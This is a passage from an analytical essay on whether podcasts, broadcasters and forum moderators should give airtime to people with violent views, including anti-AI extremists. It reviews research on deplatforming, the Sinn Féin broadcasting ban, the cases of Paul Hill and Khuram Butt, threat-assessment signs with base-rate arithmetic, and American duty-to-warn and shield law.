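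The two teams disagree about whether the ban drove people away. The economists found that users of the closed forums were no more likely than others to quit Reddit, and that the most active of them (mostly on the left) went on to post more. In the follow-up by Cima's team, nearly 16 per cent of users left, compared with less than 2 per cent of the comparison group. The teams' different definitions of a user may explain much of the disagreement. Cima's team followed people who had posted every month for four months, and such people seldom leave an ordinary forum. The economists included anyone who had commented even once in three months, and casual users often leave anyway.

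Removing leaders and leaving their followers in place can have similar effects. Jhaver and colleagues found that after the Twitter bans, supporters of the three men posted about 13 per cent less and became about 6 per cent less toxic. But of Jones's 2,935 keenest supporters, 1,234 posted significantly less after the ban and 934 posted significantly more.

Daniel Thomas and Laila Wahedi (2023) studied the removal of leading members of six hate organisations from Facebook. According to Di Lizia and Shevchenko's summary, the removals reduced the hateful content that the groups' audiences saw and produced. The people closest to the removed members showed signs of a backlash at first, but later they too engaged less with hateful content. Thomas and Wahedi worked for Meta, Facebook's owner, which gave them a rare view of what people read as well as what they wrote. Their employer also had an interest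 in the result.

### Where banned users go

Reddit's largest forum for Donald Trump's supporters, r/The_Donald, had nearly 800,000 subscribers. When Reddit stopped most members from posting in February 2020, many moved to a replacement site that the moderators had already built. A forum for "incels", men who believe their looks condemn them to loneliness, had moved to its own site in 2017. In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020) compared each community in the 120 days before its move with the 120 days after.

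After the bans, the Trump forum lost about 65 per cent of its daily active users and 55 per cent of its daily posts. Posts on the incel forum fell by 73 per cent. The researchers traced usernames that appeared on both the old and new sites and found that these people were posting less than before. The average member still wrote more on the new sites, because the most active members were the ones who moved.

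In the Trump community, among posts that mentioned the group's usual targets, such as Democrats and "leftists", the share that a program rated as toxic rose by about 42 per cent, then declined slowly. The incel forum showed no significant change.

The total effect of a ban depends on both the rise in hostility, which critics cite, and the loss of members, which defenders cite. In a hypothetical case, a forum has 10,000 members who each write ten posts a week. After a ban, 2,000 of them move to a new site and post as often as before, but the share of their posts that is hostile triples.

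| Invented forum | Before the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Share of posts that are hostile | 5% | 15% |
| Hostile posts a week | 5,000 | 3,000 |
| Possible readings a week, if every member reads every hostile post | 50 million | 6 million |

The group has lost 80 per cent of its members and those who remain are three times as hostile, yet it produces 40 per cent fewer hostile posts. If the hostile share had risen sixfold, to 30 per cent, it would have produced 6,000, more than before. With a fifth of the members left, a fivefold rise in hostility is the point at which the ban stops reducing the total. (The example also assumes that the 8,000 who did not move stopped writing hostile posts, and some of them would not.)

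The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate for the Trump forum. Its posts fell to about 45 per cent of their former number, so toxicity would have had to more than double to make up for the drop, but it rose by 42 per cent. The number of toxic posts about the members' enemies therefore fell by about a third, unless members discussed those enemies much more on the new site, and words for the enemies actually became less common there.

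Violence need not follow the same sums, because a single attacker among the 2,000 who moved would be enough.

Banned users can also change the places they move to. Voat was an imitation of Reddit that promised free speech and closed in December 2020. Tomašević, Vranić and colleagues (2025), in *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities*, studied six of its ordinary forums, on subjects such as games, technology and funny pictures, through four waves of Reddit bans. Toxicity in these forums doubled. In most months fewer than 5 per cent of the newcomers became central members, so the researchers think the newcomers changed the tone by sheer numbers. Voat was tiny, with about 43,000 people using its forum for funny posts over seven years, while Reddit's equivalent averaged more than 250,000 users a month. The study counts everyone who arrived after a ban as a newcomer,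 including people who found Voat on their own, so it can't show exactly who brought the hostility.

Close-knit groups survive a ban better than loose ones. Tomašević and colleagues found that loosely organised communities scattered across Voat's general forums, while groups with a strong shared ideology gathered in their own forums. Ahmed (2026), in *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response*, describes earlier work by Monti and colleagues that compared Reddit's fat-shaming forum with one for believers in QAnon, the conspiracy theory that a secret ring of child abusers runs the world. Both groups partly moved to Voat, but the QAnon believers were more likely to rebuild their old connections. People who share a conviction that the world is about to end probably resemble the QAnon group more than the fat-shaming group in this one respect.

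Ahmed also counted posts and comments on Voat in the 90 days before and after the bans. They rose from 180 to 46,750 in the fat-shaming community and from 3,727 to 36,051 in the QAnon one. Ahmed warns that this activity does not identify anyone who moved, even though the increases look like a mass migration. Talk about moving doesn't identify them either, and in the fat-shaming community it made up a smaller share of the conversation after the ban than before.

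*Grievance Politics vs. Policy Debates* (2026) reports that Buntain and colleagues found toxicity fell on mainstream services and rose on the alternatives after the removals of January 2021. Toxicity doesn't rise on every alternative, however. In their follow-up, Cima and colleagues cite a study of people who moved from Twitter to Gettr, a social network popular with Trump's supporters. The most politically polarised users were less toxic there, probably because they met fewer opponents. Low toxicity may therefore simply reflect agreement among users, and even a calm discussion of whom to attack would get a low toxicity score.

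Closing a whole site may not help much either. After Amazon stopped hosting Parler, another refuge for the American right, in January 2021, Parler's users did not cut their overall use of fringe sites, according to research cited in Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' study of influencers.

### Violence offline

The best evidence that moderation can affect violence comes from Germany. The NetzDG law, which took full effect in 2018, threatened large social networks with fines of up to €50 million if they failed to remove illegal posts promptly. Rafael Jiménez Durán, Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz found that Twitter became less toxic in response, as Di Lizia and Shevchenko note. They also estimated that attacks on refugees fell by about 1 per cent for each standard deviation of far-right social media use in an area. If that is right, the law prevented some assaults, but the effect is very small.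 The law also made networks delete individual posts, not remove people or communities.

In an earlier study, Müller and Schwarz found that hostile Facebook posts about refugees were associated with more attacks on refugees in towns where more people used Facebook. The link weakened during Facebook and internet outages. Outages, like the American disasters in Jetter's study of terrorism, happen at times unrelated to the violence. But an outage briefly cuts off everyone, including friends who might be planning an attack together, while a ban removes only a few people, who can go elsewhere.

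Banning the Trump forum from Reddit, however, did not stop its users from talking. The congressional committee that investigated the Capitol attack reported that users of the forum's replacement site had discussed occupying the building beforehand. But other people were making similar plans on mainstream networks, and nobody can know whether the discussion would have reached more people on Reddit or whether moderators there would have cut it short.

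Studies of bans will struggle to show whether they prevent attacks. For *The Big Ban Theory*, Cerulli, Cima and colleagues (2026) assembled data on 25 Reddit bans and lesser restrictions, with about 339,000 users, because earlier datasets typically covered only one or a few. At an invented rate of one attack per 100,000 users a year, this group would commit three or four attacks a year. Even a ban that halved that rate would prevent only one or two, which a researcher could not distinguish from chance.

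### The voices of Sinn Féin

Britain's 1988 broadcasting ban is a closer parallel to refusing interviews. That October, the home secretary, Douglas Hurd, ordered the BBC and the commercial broadcasters not to transmit the voices of people speaking for eleven Northern Irish organisations. The best known was Sinn Féin, a legal party with an elected member of Parliament. It was the political wing of the Irish Republican Army (IRA), which was fighting to end British rule in Northern Ireland. Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister, had said in 1985 that democracies should starve terrorists of the "oxygen of publicity".

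The order covered voices but not words, so broadcasters soon realised they could show Sinn Féin's president, Gerry Adams, speaking while an actor read out what he was saying. They could also use his real voice in reports of election campaigns. Even so, researchers at the Glasgow University Media Group found that the party's appearances on television news fell by more than half in the first year. Dubbing was inconvenient, and editors probably wanted to avoid trouble.

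Their caution affected other people too. The regulator of commercial television and radio kept a Pogues song off the air because it defended six men convicted of the IRA's Birmingham bombings. The Court of Appeal cleared all six in 1991.

The ban reduced Sinn Féin's reach on television, but it is hard to find any effect on the party's support or on the violence. Sinn Féin won 11.4 per cent of the Northern Irish vote at the general election of 1987 and 10 per cent in 1992, then about 12 per cent in the local elections of 1993. About 75 to 100 people died in the conflict in each full year of the ban up to 1993. The IRA declared a ceasefire on 31 August 1994, which led the government to lift the ban just over two weeks later, but nothing suggests that the ban brought about the ceasefire. Nobody can say whether more people would have died if Adams had spoken in his own voice, because there is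 no equivalent case without the ban to compare.

A podcast that turns down a guest but has its host read out his messages repeats the British arrangement. Listeners don't hear the guest's voice and manner, which may be what they find sympathetic, but his argument gets the same airtime.

### Declining one interview

Declining to interview someone does much less than closing his account, because he keeps his followers, friends and existing channels. The 63 per cent fall in searches followed the removal of people who already had an audience, so it doesn't show that refusing an unknown guest would have a similar effect. The Sky News experiments give a stronger reason to refuse, since one short clip was enough to shift listeners a little.

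Most of the harms of bans don't apply to refusing an interview either. A refusal doesn't send a community to another site or leave behind a more extreme core. Few people will hear about it unless the guest publishes the rejection and presents himself as a victim of censorship. So an editor who says that refusing extremists "only drives them underground" is relying on research about platform bans. Studies of average users can't settle whether rejection could push a particular guest towards violence.

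A bigger problem is that a friendlier programme may book a guest whom another has refused, and the public then hears a more persuasive, unchallenged version of the interview. Jhaver and colleagues suspect that bans work best when several large platforms act in quick succession, as they did against Alex Jones in 2018, but podcasts rarely coordinate like that. A host who is confident of challenging the guest firmly therefore has to consider who else is likely to book them. Hosts can easily abuse this argument, though, because any of them can imagine a worse host who might do the interview.

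Deleting a published episode, as John Sherman did with *For Humanity*, is closer to a ban. But the research is most useful to moderators of campaigners' forums and chat servers, because they actually remove people. After the Great Ban, most of the displaced regulars stayed on Reddit and became slightly less toxic there. But Reddit is enormous, and its users had thousands of other forums to go to. A small group that bans a frightened member may be cutting him off from the only place where he discusses extinction with people who oppose violence.

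## Does being heard make a person less likely to act, and can an interviewer tell who will?

The fear of cutting somebody off rests on the old safety-valve argument that people who can air a grievance in public feel less need to act on it, so refusing to hear them makes violence more likely.

The argument that being heard makes a person less likely to act has three premises: people with a strong grievance want to express it, expressing it makes them feel less pressure to act, and if nobody lets them express it, force is their only remaining option.

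Few people would dispute the first premise, but it helps a broadcaster less than it seems to, because someone with a grievance has usually found an outlet long before a producer calls. Daniel Moreno-Gama could already speak to his family and on two campaign groups' forums, so an interview offered him a larger audience rather than a first chance to speak.

It is doubtful that venting reduces anger. In *Does Venting Anger Feed or Extinguish the Flame?* (2002), Brad Bushman had 600 students receive an insulting review of an essay they had written. Some then hit a punching bag while thinking about the person who had insulted them, some hit it while thinking about getting fit, and the rest sat quietly. Those who had thought about the insult were the angriest afterwards and the most aggressive towards the reviewer. Those who had sat quietly were the least aggressive. Hitting a punching bag is very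 different from having a conversation, and a host who listens carefully and offers a different way to see things may well calm a guest. But a host who takes a guest through his grievance again, point by point, in front of admirers, may be having him do something closer to what Bushman's angriest group did.

The third premise is literally false, because a person turned down by one podcast still has other outlets. He may be more likely to act if he believes peaceful methods are useless, and airtime does little to change that belief. If he wants the AI companies shut down, an hour-long interview won't achieve that. "Being heard" can mean getting to speak or getting something done, and the best evidence for the safety valve concerns getting something done.

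### Far-right violence in 18 countries

That evidence comes from *Right-Wing Terrorism and Violence in Western Europe* (2017), by the Norwegian terrorism researcher Jacob Aasland Ravndal. He compiled 578 serious incidents, 190 of them deadly, in 18 countries between 1990 and 2015, and asked why some countries had so many more than others. No single cause explained the differences. France and Switzerland, for instance, had plenty of immigration without extensive far-right violence.

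He therefore looked for combinations of causes. He gave each country a score of 0, 0.25, 0.75 or 1 on each condition. A country's fit with a combination is the lowest of its scores on the conditions involved, because a combination is only as complete as its weakest part. In northern Europe the violent countries combined high immigration, little support for radical-right parties, and heavy public repression of radical-right people and opinions. ("Radical" here means people who work through elections. Ravndal keeps "extreme" for those who reject democracy.)

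| Country | High immigration | Weak radical-right parties | Repression | Fit (lowest of the three) | Violence score | Deadly attacks per million people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.9 |
| Germany | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.0 |
| UK | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Netherlands | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| Denmark | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.2 |

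The contrast between Sweden and Denmark supports the safety-valve argument well. Both countries took in many immigrants. Danish voters gave radical-right parties a substantial share of the vote and nobody did much to suppress them, while Sweden's mainstream shut the radical right out. Denmark had one deadly far-right attack in 26 years and Sweden had 17. *Explaining Right-Wing Terrorism and Violence* concludes that, paradoxically, measures meant to hold back radical-right politics seem to increase extreme-right violence. Braun and Koopmans's finding that German counties with more far-right voters had less violence also supports the argument.

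The pattern rests on few countries, though. Belgium and France fit the northern combination slightly, and the rest of the fit comes from the first four countries in the table. The fit scores total 3.75, and the countries' violence scores match 3.25 of that, or 87 per cent. The whole shortfall comes from the Netherlands, which had the same conditions as Britain but much less violence. Ravndal wonders whether Dutch liberalism kept violence lower.

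Leaving the radical right alone doesn't guarantee peace either. Italy, Spain and Greece all scored zero for repression and all had extensive violence, which Ravndal links to economic hardship, a history of dictatorship and fighting with left-wing militants. He also points to Russia, where a sizeable militant movement faced very little repression and killed a great many people.

Governments may also clamp down on the far right because of violence, and a single score covering 26 years cannot show which came first. Deadly far-right attacks in western Europe became much rarer after the 1990s while radical-right parties gained power, as the safety-valve argument would predict, but ordinary murders became rarer too, so the decline may have had another cause. Ravndal calls his findings provisional and suggests only that openness and dialogue "might" work better than repression.

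The bigger difficulty for an editor is that Ravndal's repression score does not cover whether broadcasters interviewed extremists. It reflects how other parties treated the radical right and how governments dealt with racist groups and crimes. In his own account of the safety valve, winning votes and then influence over policy releases the pressure, and a podcast cannot give a guest either one.

The attackers he studied are also a poor comparison for a podcast guest. Gangs and loose groups carried out 238 of the 523 completed attacks, and people acting alone carried out 121. Many of the gang members were skinheads, for whom fighting was much of the appeal. Even a conclusive result about countries would not show how an interview affects one person.

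### Paul Hill

Paul Hill, a former Presbyterian minister in Florida, argued that if people may use force to protect a born child, they may also use it to protect an unborn one. In March 1993 Michael Griffin murdered David Gunn, a doctor who performed abortions in Pensacola. Two days later Hill telephoned the talk-show host Phil Donahue, and three days after that he appeared on Donahue's programme, according to Christianity Today's *Florida Shootings Stifle Pro-lifers* (1994). He defended the killing a few feet from Gunn's son, according to The Meteor's *It All Started in Pensacola*.

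Hill went on to appear on other talk shows. He founded a tiny group called Defensive Action and wrote a statement that called Griffin's use of lethal force justifiable if its purpose was to defend the unborn. The Southern Poverty Law Center's *The Signers* lists Hill and 33 others who signed it.

On 8 December 1993 Hill was a studio guest on *Nightline*, ABC's late-night news programme, where he debated whether such killings were right with Helen Alvaré, who spoke for the Catholic bishops' anti-abortion committee. In *Koppel's "Tough Question": Should Doctors Be Killed?*, the media watchdog FAIR complained that nobody in the studio disputed Hill's premise that abortion kills a child, so the two guests argued only about tactics. FAIR counted 12 recorded clips of people who defended violence and three of people who supported abortion rights. Hill also boasted on air of his influence over Rachelle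 Shannon, who had shot and wounded a doctor in Kansas. He had sent her an essay in favour of deadly force. FAIR, evidently writing before Hill had hurt anybody, asked whether people might die because *Nightline* had given him a platform.

Many other opponents of abortion tried to stop him. The elders of his church told him not to appear on *Donahue* and to stop writing in defence of killing, and excommunicated him when he ignored them. In April 1994 leaders of the main anti-abortion groups argued with him at a meeting in Chicago. That year he told the writer Tom Junod that he had no interest in killing doctors and merely "advocates the advocacy of force".

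By then Hill also protested regularly at the Ladies Center, a Pensacola clinic, with placards calling for violence against abortion doctors, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Doctor, Volunteer Slain Outside Abortion Clinic* (1994). On 10 June he allegedly screamed through a clinic window. The FBI sent an agent, who found that he had not trespassed or made any direct threat, according to The Moscow Times' *Abortion Doctor Rejected Police Escort*. A week later the local police arrested him for noise. *Florida v. Hill*, an encyclopedia's account of the case, reports that clinic workers wanted federal officials to arrest him under a new law protecting access to clinics, but the officials declined.

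On 29 July 1994 Hill killed John Britton, a doctor at the clinic, and James Barrett, the volunteer escorting him, and wounded Barrett's wife. A jury convicted him, and Florida executed him in 2003.

Hardly anyone with Hill's views had ever received so much airtime, and he killed two people within 17 months of his first broadcast. Someone who believes that being heard acts as a safety valve could reply that he was shut out everywhere else. His church had expelled him and the mainstream groups had disowned him. In May 1994 blocking a patient's way into a clinic became a federal crime, and in June the Supreme Court upheld protest-free zones around clinics. That reading is fair and resembles Ravndal's northern pattern, but it means that Hill lacked influence and that months of television did not make up for it.

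Hill had made up his mind about Gunn's murder before he called Donahue, so Judie Brown, president of the anti-abortion American Life League, went too far when she said on the day of the killings, "He is the creation of the tabloid talk show." But television did make him the country's best-known defender of killing abortion doctors, and a man in that role may find it harder to back down or to explain why he leaves the killing to others. This is a guess about Hill's mind, but interviewers should consider it when they introduce an obscure guest as the voice of a cause.

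### Khuram Butt

Khuram Butt belonged to al-Muhajiroun, a banned Islamist network in Britain. In February 2015 he planned to take his family to Turkey, perhaps to join the Islamic State group in Syria, but his wife's relatives took his passport. A television crew filmed him that July and August, according to Jamestown Foundation's *2 Years Later Analyzing the 2017 London Bridge Attack*, and Channel 4 broadcast *The Jihadis Next Door* in January 2016. It showed him in Regent's Park with other members of the network, praying with a black flag like the one Islamic State uses. In a clip later shown at the inquest into the London Bridge attack, he smiled as he called the British government "extreme" and complained about its foreign policy.

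On 3 June 2017 Butt and two other men killed eight people at London Bridge and Borough Market. Police shot all three attackers dead within ten minutes.

The officer who led the police investigation of Butt told the inquest that he had not known Butt was in the programme (Dearden, 2019, *Police investigating ringleader 'did not know' he featured in jihadi documentary*). Another police team had reviewed the broadcast and found no offences worth investigating. The officer said his own team already knew that Butt mixed with the extremists in the programme. If so, they could have learned little from it, although it is still startling that he did not know Butt had been on national television.

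Butt's relatives said that he had brought shame on the family by appearing in the programme and that they had made him apologise, according to BBC News' *London Bridge attacker 'like lion out of cage' with Anjem Choudary*. So the broadcast led people close to him to confront him, which is one of the better outcomes a defender of platforming could hope for. A few months later London Underground hired him, and its background checks missed the programme.

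BBC News' *London Bridge inquest* reported that Mark Lucraft, the Chief Coroner of England and Wales, was not convinced that MI5, Britain's domestic security service, or the police had missed any chance to prevent the attack. His *Regulation 28 Report on Action to Prevent Future Deaths* (2019) later listed his concerns about the investigation of Butt, including MI5's two suspensions of its inquiry, the tool it had used to rate the danger, and calls from the public that never reached the right officers. In the evidence that reporters described, nobody claimed that the film had encouraged Butt or calmed him.

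Butt's case is a weaker test of the safety-valve theory than Hill's, because he was one of several men in a documentary and nobody gave him a long interview. He had also been talking freely for years to friends, colleagues and relatives.

### Two attackers and the guests who went home

These cases show that giving someone airtime does not always prevent violence, but they cannot show how often it does. Measuring that would require a list of everyone with violent views who has given an interview, a list of comparable people whom producers turned down, and a count of the attackers in each group. Nobody seems to have compiled this data, and news coverage is a poor substitute because a guest who gave an interview in 1995 and then lived quietly for 30 years has no reason to appear in it.

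They also don't show that airtime caused the attacks. Producers look for the most extreme person who is willing to talk, so their guests would include more future attackers than a random sample of angry people even if broadcasting had no effect. Before they went on air, Hill had defended a murder and Butt had apparently tried to reach a war zone. Butt attacked about 17 months after his appearance, and in that time he was arrested for fraud and lost his job.

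All 34 people who signed Hill's statement publicly endorsed a killing if the killer's motive was to protect the unborn. Some already had convictions for violence against clinics, but Hill was the one who went on to kill a doctor. Even in a group this extreme, an interviewer who picked one person and predicted they would commit murder would almost certainly have been wrong.

### People who threaten and people who prepare

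An interviewer who cannot rely on the conversation to calm a guest may still want to know whether the guest is dangerous. Specialists use a structured method called threat assessment to judge whether a particular person is moving towards violence. Much of the method comes from protecting politicians and other public figures, and it starts from the difference between making a threat and posing one.

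Robert Fein and Bryan Vossekuil set out that difference in *Assassination in the United States* (1999), a study for the US Secret Service of 83 people who had attacked a prominent person or come close to doing so. Fewer than one in ten had sent a direct threat to the target or to the police beforehand. Someone who wants an attack to succeed has good reason not to warn the target, while someone who wants to frighten the target has to make the threat known and need not prepare anything. When an FBI agent looked into Hill in June 1994, seven weeks before Hill killed two people, the agent checked for direct threats, among other things, and found none.

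Attackers are less discreet with everyone else. J. Reid Meloy, a forensic psychologist, and Mary Ellen O'Toole, a former FBI profiler, gave the standard account of such disclosures, known as leakage, in *The Concept of Leakage in Threat Assessment* (2011). Their definition covers diaries, letters, blogs and videos as well as remarks to another person, so it also covers a podcast or a private message to one of its reporters.

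Attackers often reveal their intent to others beforehand, which researchers call leakage. In *Bombing Alone* (2014), Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert studied 119 people who had carried out or planned terrorist attacks on their own in Europe and the United States. In 64 per cent of cases, the person had told family or friends about the intention. Other people knew about the grievance in 82 per cent of cases and about the extremist beliefs in 79 per cent. In *Foreshadowing Targeted Violence* (2018), James Silver, Horgan and Gill found a similar rate of leakage, 58 per cent, among 115 people who had committed public mass murder in the United States.

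Most of these attackers said something to someone beforehand. But more than a third in each study told nobody, as far as the researchers could discover, so a guest who discloses nothing may still be planning an attack. Researchers know about many of the disclosures only because, after the attack, journalists and police questioned everyone the attacker knew. A remark that sounds like a warning at a trial may have sounded like drunken nonsense when the attacker made it.

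Both studies are limited in a more basic way for predicting attacks, because they start with attackers and look back at what those people had disclosed. An interviewer hears the disclosure first and wants to know whether an attack will follow. To answer that, researchers have to compare attackers with people who said similar things but did not attack.

*Some Warning Behaviors Discriminate Between School Shooters and Other Students of Concern* (2014), by Meloy, Jens Hoffmann and colleagues, makes one such comparison, between a small group of German school shooters and pupils who had caused alarm but had no intention of attacking. Five kinds of behaviour were clearly more common among the shooters: planning and preparation, a growing obsession with a person or cause, identification with earlier attackers, a first act of violence unconnected with the plan, and signs that the person felt out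 of time or alternatives. Leakage and direct threats were not among the five. Harmless pupils come to a school's attention because of alarming talk, so that talk does little to distinguish them from dangerous ones. The same is probably true of people a producer finds by searching forums for alarming posts.

### What a named target adds to angry words

A named target, travel, weapons, a deadline and farewells deserve more weight than rhetoric. Most of them take effort, and some make it harder to turn back.

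A guest who knows which evening an executive goes to the gym is more worrying than one who rages against "the labs," because he has researched a specific person. Travel is a sign of planning, particularly if he can't explain the trip. A new weapon matters more than one he has owned for years, especially if he mentions it while talking about his enemies. A deadline suggests that he is no longer debating whether to act. Farewells, such as giving away a pet or telling a friend not to worry about him after the weekend, suggest that he does not expect to come back.

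Each of these signs can also appear in someone who doesn't intend to hurt anyone else. A man who tells a podcast that he is flying to San Francisco on the 14th to confront the head of an AI company may be going to hold up a placard. The members of Stop AI who blocked OpenAI's doors had a target, a date and often a journey to make, but they planned a sit-in. Someone who says goodbye may be thinking of suicide and have no wish to harm others. That is also urgent, but it needs a different kind of help. In most of these cases, a weapon or a statement that peaceful methods are finished would be stronger evidence of violent intent than another detail about the trip.

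Sam Kirchner's colleagues at Stop AI were right to be alarmed when he renounced nonviolence and disappeared, even though no attack followed, because a warning sign raises the odds of violence even if violence remains unlikely.

### Ten thousand angry talkers

How much a warning sign raises the odds that someone will act can be calculated. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 people talk violently about AI and 5 of them will act. Suppose also that some sign, such as naming a target and travelling to the target's city, is present in 80 per cent of those who will act and 2 per cent of those who won't.

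| Invented example | Will act | Will not act | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the sign | 4 | 200 | 204 |
| Does not show it | 1 | 9,795 | 9,796 |
| Total | 5 | 9,995 | 10,000 |

The sign appears in 4 of the 5 people who will attack (80 per cent) and in about 200 of the 9,995 who won't (2 per cent). A host who assumed that everyone with the sign would attack would be wrong about 98 times out of 100, and would also miss the one attacker who doesn't show it.

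But the sign is still useful. Before anyone looked for it, each person's chance of acting was 5 in 10,000, or 0.05 per cent. Among the people who show it, the chance is 4 in 204, or about 2 per cent, which is roughly forty times as high. That risk is far too high to ignore, though it is also far too low to justify treating someone as a criminal. The interviewer's duties to the police or the target then depend on law and ethics as well as the numbers.

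The forty comes from dividing 80 per cent by 2 per cent. This is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much a sign should change the estimate of a person's risk. A sign present in 80 per cent of attackers is of little use if it is also common among everybody else. Suppose the sign were a furious post about AI executives, and 20 per cent of the harmless people had written one. It would then pick out about 2,003 people, only 4 of them attackers, and the risk for each would be 0.2 per cent, only four times what it was before the sign was considered. In the original example, catching all 5 attackers instead of 4 would raise the risk among the people picked out only from 2.0 to 2.4 per cent, so it is far more useful to find something that harmless people rarely do.

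If a second sign, just as good as the first and unrelated to it, were also required, about 3 of the 4 attackers and only 4 of the 200 harmless people would remain, and each of them would have close to a 50% chance of acting. Real signs are seldom unrelated, though. Someone on his way to a protest has a target, a ticket and a date all for the same peaceful reason, and an interviewer who counted those as three separate warnings would badly overestimate the danger. A new weapon would be stronger evidence, because most protesters don't buy one.

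Nobody knows the true figures for people who talk violently about AI. The number who will act could be none or fifty, and the risk among those who show a sign would rise or fall roughly in proportion. But as long as attackers are very rare, as they are under most plausible figures, most of the people any single sign picks out will be harmless.

### What MI5 made of Butt

Professionals with far better information than a podcast host also struggle to predict who will act. MI5 assessed Butt twice with a tool that scores the intent and capability of people who might attack alone. In September 2015 it rated his intent strong and his capability weak, which made him a "medium risk". In May 2017, the month before the attack, it lowered his intent to moderate and raised his capability to moderate, and the overall result was "unresolved risk".

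An MI5 witness accepted that such ratings were imprecise but said they had not led the service to scale back its work on Butt. Families of the dead questioned why capability counted at all when a crude attack needs no special skill. MI5's side answered that capability also covers a person's readiness to break the law and use violence. The Chief Coroner of England and Wales asked MI5 to consider testing the tool's reliability.

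But he declined to tell investigators to take extremist material more seriously. Butt had viewed a lot of it, including material about martyrdom, but so had many other suspects who never planned anything. "To prioritise everybody is to prioritise nobody," he wrote. Newsrooms that report every ugly remark to the police would create the same problem, since somebody would then have to pick the four out of the thousands.

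An interviewer has some advantages over MI5. The guest has agreed to talk, may want to impress the host, and may tell a stranger things he would hide from his family. The host can also ask whether he has a particular person in mind. A disclosure is valuable evidence, much more so than a denial, as Hill's answer to Junod showed.

A judgement about whether someone will act also goes out of date. The lead police investigator said he would have acted on one of Butt's final preparations if he had known of it, but Butt made it only hours before the attack. Moreno-Gama named no date or journey in January, and prosecutors say he travelled to San Francisco in April. A host who had met him once had no earlier behaviour to compare with what he saw. Threat assessors look above all for change, such as a new weapon, a sudden break with friends or a new sense that time has run out. A moderator who has read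 somebody's posts for two years, or a colleague who shares an office with him, is often better placed to notice such changes than a skilled interviewer who has recorded him for an hour.

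## When must, or should, a journalist warn the police or the target?

An interviewer or moderator who notices a worrying change has to decide whether to tell anyone. A duty to warn is a legal or moral obligation to alert the police or a likely victim to a threat. American journalists almost never have a legal duty to warn. British and German journalists sometimes do, and could go to prison for keeping quiet.

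### The therapist's duty

American law on warning comes mostly from a case about one murder. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a psychologist at the university hospital that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from Brazil. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have found out who she was. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They questioned him, thought he was rational and let him go when he promised to stay away from her. The psychologist's superior then ordered staff to take no further action. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her that October.

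Her parents sued, and in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or by professional standards should know, that a patient is a serious danger to somebody must take reasonable care to protect that person. This may mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking other steps. The judgment's best-known line is about confidentiality: "The protective privilege ends where the public peril begins." People generally have no legal duty to control someone else's behaviour or to warn those he might hurt, but the court made an exception because a therapist has a special relationship with a patient.

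An interviewer has no such relationship with a guest, because he neither treats the guest nor claims professional skill in predicting violence. Courts have not extended the duty to reporters.

Even therapists have a narrower duty to warn than is commonly thought. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a boy who had said he would kill a child in the neighbourhood, and he killed one within a day. The California Supreme Court held that the county had no duty to warn anyone, because the boy had not threatened an identifiable victim. California's legislature later limited therapists' liability to cases where a patient makes a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable person. In 1999, the Texas Supreme Court declined to create a duty to warn at all. If Daniel Moreno-Gama, who lived in Texas, had told a therapist there that he was interested in "Luigi-ing some tech CEOs",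 the therapist would have had no duty to warn any of them.

Broadcasters can owe a duty of care to strangers if they create the danger themselves. In 1970 a Los Angeles radio station offered a prize to the first listener to reach a disc jockey who was driving around the area. Two teenagers racing to catch him forced another car off the road and killed its driver. The California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station in *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975). Later courts have read the case narrowly, and an ordinary interview is very different from the station's contest. But a host who dares a guest to prove that he means it is acting more like the station than a host who listens and asks questions.

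### Silence and concealment

Federal law makes it a crime, called misprision of felony, to know of a felony, conceal it and fail to report it. The maximum sentence is three years. Judges have long required some act of concealment, such as lying to an investigator or hiding evidence. The statute also covers only felonies that somebody has already committed, so a plan for next month will usually fall outside it. However, a plan can already be a crime if two people have agreed on it, and so can a threat sent across state lines. A producer who says nothing about either isn't concealing it, but he may be committing a crime if he wipes the recording when he hears that the FBI is interested.

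A few states have broader laws. Ohio makes it an offence to knowingly fail to report a felony, and Texas makes it an offence to fail to report a felony you witnessed if it may have killed or seriously injured someone. Both laws concern crimes that have happened or are happening.

American law rarely requires reporters to go to the authorities, but it can require them to testify. In *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972), the US Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not let reporters refuse to testify before a grand jury about crimes they have seen. One of the reporters in the case had watched two men making hashish.

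Most states have shield laws that protect journalists who refuse to disclose what they know. California's is part of the state constitution. A judge there cannot hold a reporter in contempt for refusing to name a source or hand over unpublished notes and recordings, even if the reporter never promised confidentiality. In 2006 a state appeals court applied the law to people who ran websites with news about Apple, so a podcast that does its own reporting probably qualifies.

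The shield law only protects a journalist's refusal to disclose information. The protection belongs to the journalist rather than the source, so the journalist is free to volunteer information to the police, although people sometimes cite the law as a reason not to. In most states, including California, a person who reports a threat in good faith also faces little risk from a defamation suit.

The law matters more after an arrest. In 1999 the California Supreme Court decided that prosecutors could not use contempt to force a television station to hand over unaired parts of an interview with a jailed murder suspect. A defendant can sometimes get such material, because the right to a fair trial can outweigh the journalist's protection. If the same rules apply to the full recording of Longview's January interview, Moreno-Gama's lawyers might get it in state court even though the district attorney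 could not. Federal court is less predictable, because Congress has never passed a shield law for journalists.

### Breaking a promise of anonymity

A journalist who warns the police may have to break a promise to the source. The main American case on broken promises, which did not involve violence, arose from Minnesota's 1982 election for governor. Dan Cohen, who worked for the Republican campaign, gave reporters court records of an opposing candidate's minor offences after they promised not to name him as the source. Editors at the two big newspapers in Minneapolis and St Paul overruled their reporters and printed Cohen's name, and he lost his job the same day. The editors thought voters should know where the smear had come from.

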